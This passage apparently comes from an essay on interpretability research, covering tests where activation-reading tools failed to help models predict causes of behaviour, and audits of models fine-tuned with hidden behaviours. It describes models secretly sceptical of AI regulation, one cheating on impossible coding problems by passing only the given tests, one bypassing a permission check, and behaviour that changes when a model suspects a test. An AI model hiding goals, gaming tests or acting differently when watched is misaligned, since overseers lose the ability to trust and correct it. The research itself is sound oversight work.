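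| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and none helped Opus predict the smaller Qwen3-8B either. Scores still didn't improve when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the amount of text each call returned, or when they had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings.

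Two of the tools made Gemini much worse at prediction, while GPT-5.5 and Opus became hardly any worse. However, each predictor chose what to look up, so those choices may explain part of the difference.

The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

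Sometimes a tool's output was misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer called xqc, whom the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

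Most outputs were redundant because they usually mentioned only the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, both of which were already in the transcript given to Opus. The missing information was the causal connection between the two, which the autoencoder's descriptions stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. For an observer with no other information, the presence or absence of such a clue would provide about 0.02 bits of information about whether a claim was true. But when Karvonen and colleagues added the clues to the predictions from the transcript, the score rose by only 0.001. By Jung and Nardelli's measure, the clues therefore had almost no value for someone who had read the transcript.

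### Why similar tools can find a secret word

Activation-reading tools have done better on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide something. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

In that test, the word appears nowhere in the conversation, so an observer can look for an active concept that the text doesn't account for. In the CHIVE test, the cause is something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and nothing marks it as unusual. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to this difference. Their explanation fits the relational account well, because a tool adds most when the observer has no other source for what it reveals. But the two tests also use different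 models and ask different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the observer's knowledge.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a related problem in evaluating oracles. An oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer a question from that text alone. Such an oracle would be useful only to someone who couldn't see the conversation.

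Results with fine-tuned models are also less uniform than the contrast suggests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. One group of models was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. For the version easiest to audit, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Across all behaviours in the easiest class of models, tools that used the models' internals raised average success only from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The most successful tool had the models continue many pieces of raw text, without reading their activations, and raised overall success from 35.5% to 58.0%.

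The investigator sometimes had good evidence but couldn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. A tool can therefore fail a test because it doesn't reveal useful evidence or because the investigator can't use the evidence it reveals.

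### What a null result can establish

In CHIVE, these tools, used in these ways, gave three capable observers no measurable help with one kind of question. The activations may still contain further information about the answers, and someone might be able to get it from the tools' outputs. Some of the claims may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much the observers' predictions could have improved.

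But it would be too easy to explain every failure by saying that a better observer would have succeeded. The predictors were strong models, and they had the benefit of the overnight search for better instructions. Anyone who still thinks the tools reveal the causes of ordinary behaviour should be able to name an observer the tools help. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers specify who can act on a finding and compare their methods with standard alternatives; in this test, the alternative was just reading the conversation.

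The question being asked could matter more than the observer. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such tools to study what a model believed, for example whether it regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate. Editing the prompt can't directly settle what the model believed. They add that such a claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model would have behaved differently with another belief. That is again a counterfactual claim, and their results suggest that the tools are weak evidence for it.

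In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, one author called the test fair but not the strongest case for interpretability. He expects tools to be most useful where experiments on behaviour are hard to design. For example, a model may refrain from harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to build a realistic test in which it could do serious harm. That seems right, but a tool's output is also hardest to verify in such cases.

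Another defence is that the tools suggest hypotheses that people can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The autoencoder's suggestions would have been new to some observers, but not to one who could ask a language model for ideas.

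### Help for weak simulators, harm for strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues also used the CHIVE experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B could judge claims about itself roughly as well as Opus 4.8 could from the same transcripts. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. In this experiment, the observer gained no detectable advantage from being the system it was predicting.

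They also trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to write reports explaining their own behavior, since a yes or no isn't an explanation. Each report listed causes and the edits that would reveal them. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, acted as simulators by reading a transcript, with or without the report, and judging the same kind of claims as before.

Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the simulators, although Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations helped with questions about tables of data. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones worse. This happened with both Qwen models.

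This evidence comes closer than most so far to the reversal that the relational account predicts. The transcripts, claims and explanations were the same, and only the simulator changed. The trained model's explanations should be more useful to a weak simulator, and the untrained model's more useful to a strong one. But the reversal concerns how useful explanations are, so someone could accept it and still hold that a network's own transparency depends only on its form.

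### Did the observers differ, or were the explanations false?

On the relational reading, a weak simulator may miss possible causes in a long transcript, so even an imperfect list of them helps. A strong simulator gains less from the list because it already finds most of them without it.

But this doesn't explain why the strong simulators got worse. Karvonen and colleagues think these simulators followed confident, specific suggestions that were often wrong. A separate test supports this. The researchers added hints to questions, such as the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, and measured whether removing the hint changed the model's answer. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't, so even a clever observer would learn almost nothing from that explanation about whether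 the opinion had mattered. The larger model did better, attributing its answer to the opinion in 61% of cases where it had mattered and 31% where it hadn't.

The second reading, that the explanations were bad and only the amount of damage varied, can't fully explain the results either. The weak simulators improved, so the explanations must have contained something true that those simulators could use. Preliminary evidence also suggests that training made the explanations more accurate in one respect. When a behaviour had a single clear trigger, the trained models mentioned it more often than the untrained ones did.

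Both readings can be partly right. Suppose that following the explanations gives the right answer for 65 of 100 claims. A weak simulator that gets 58 right on its own improves by following them, and a strong one that gets 75 right on its own gets worse. The explanations' accuracy doesn't depend on who reads them, but whether they help depends on what the reader could do without them and how much the reader relies on them.

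Someone with an intrinsic account of what makes an explanation good therefore has to accept that accuracy doesn't determine whether an explanation helps. But the harm depended on the explanations being false, and whether an explanation is false depends only on the explanation and the model, which a defender of the relational account has to accept. She also can't use mutual information or usable information as measures here, because both assume an observer who can ignore whatever doesn't help her. The strong simulators didn't ignore the explanations, although they would have done better if they had.

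Karvonen and colleagues' results don't show how much of the reversal comes from each source. To find out, researchers could give the same simulators only explanations whose suggested edits someone had already tested. If the strong simulators stopped getting worse, false explanations would account for the harm. If they still gained less than the weak ones, the remaining difference would come from the observers.
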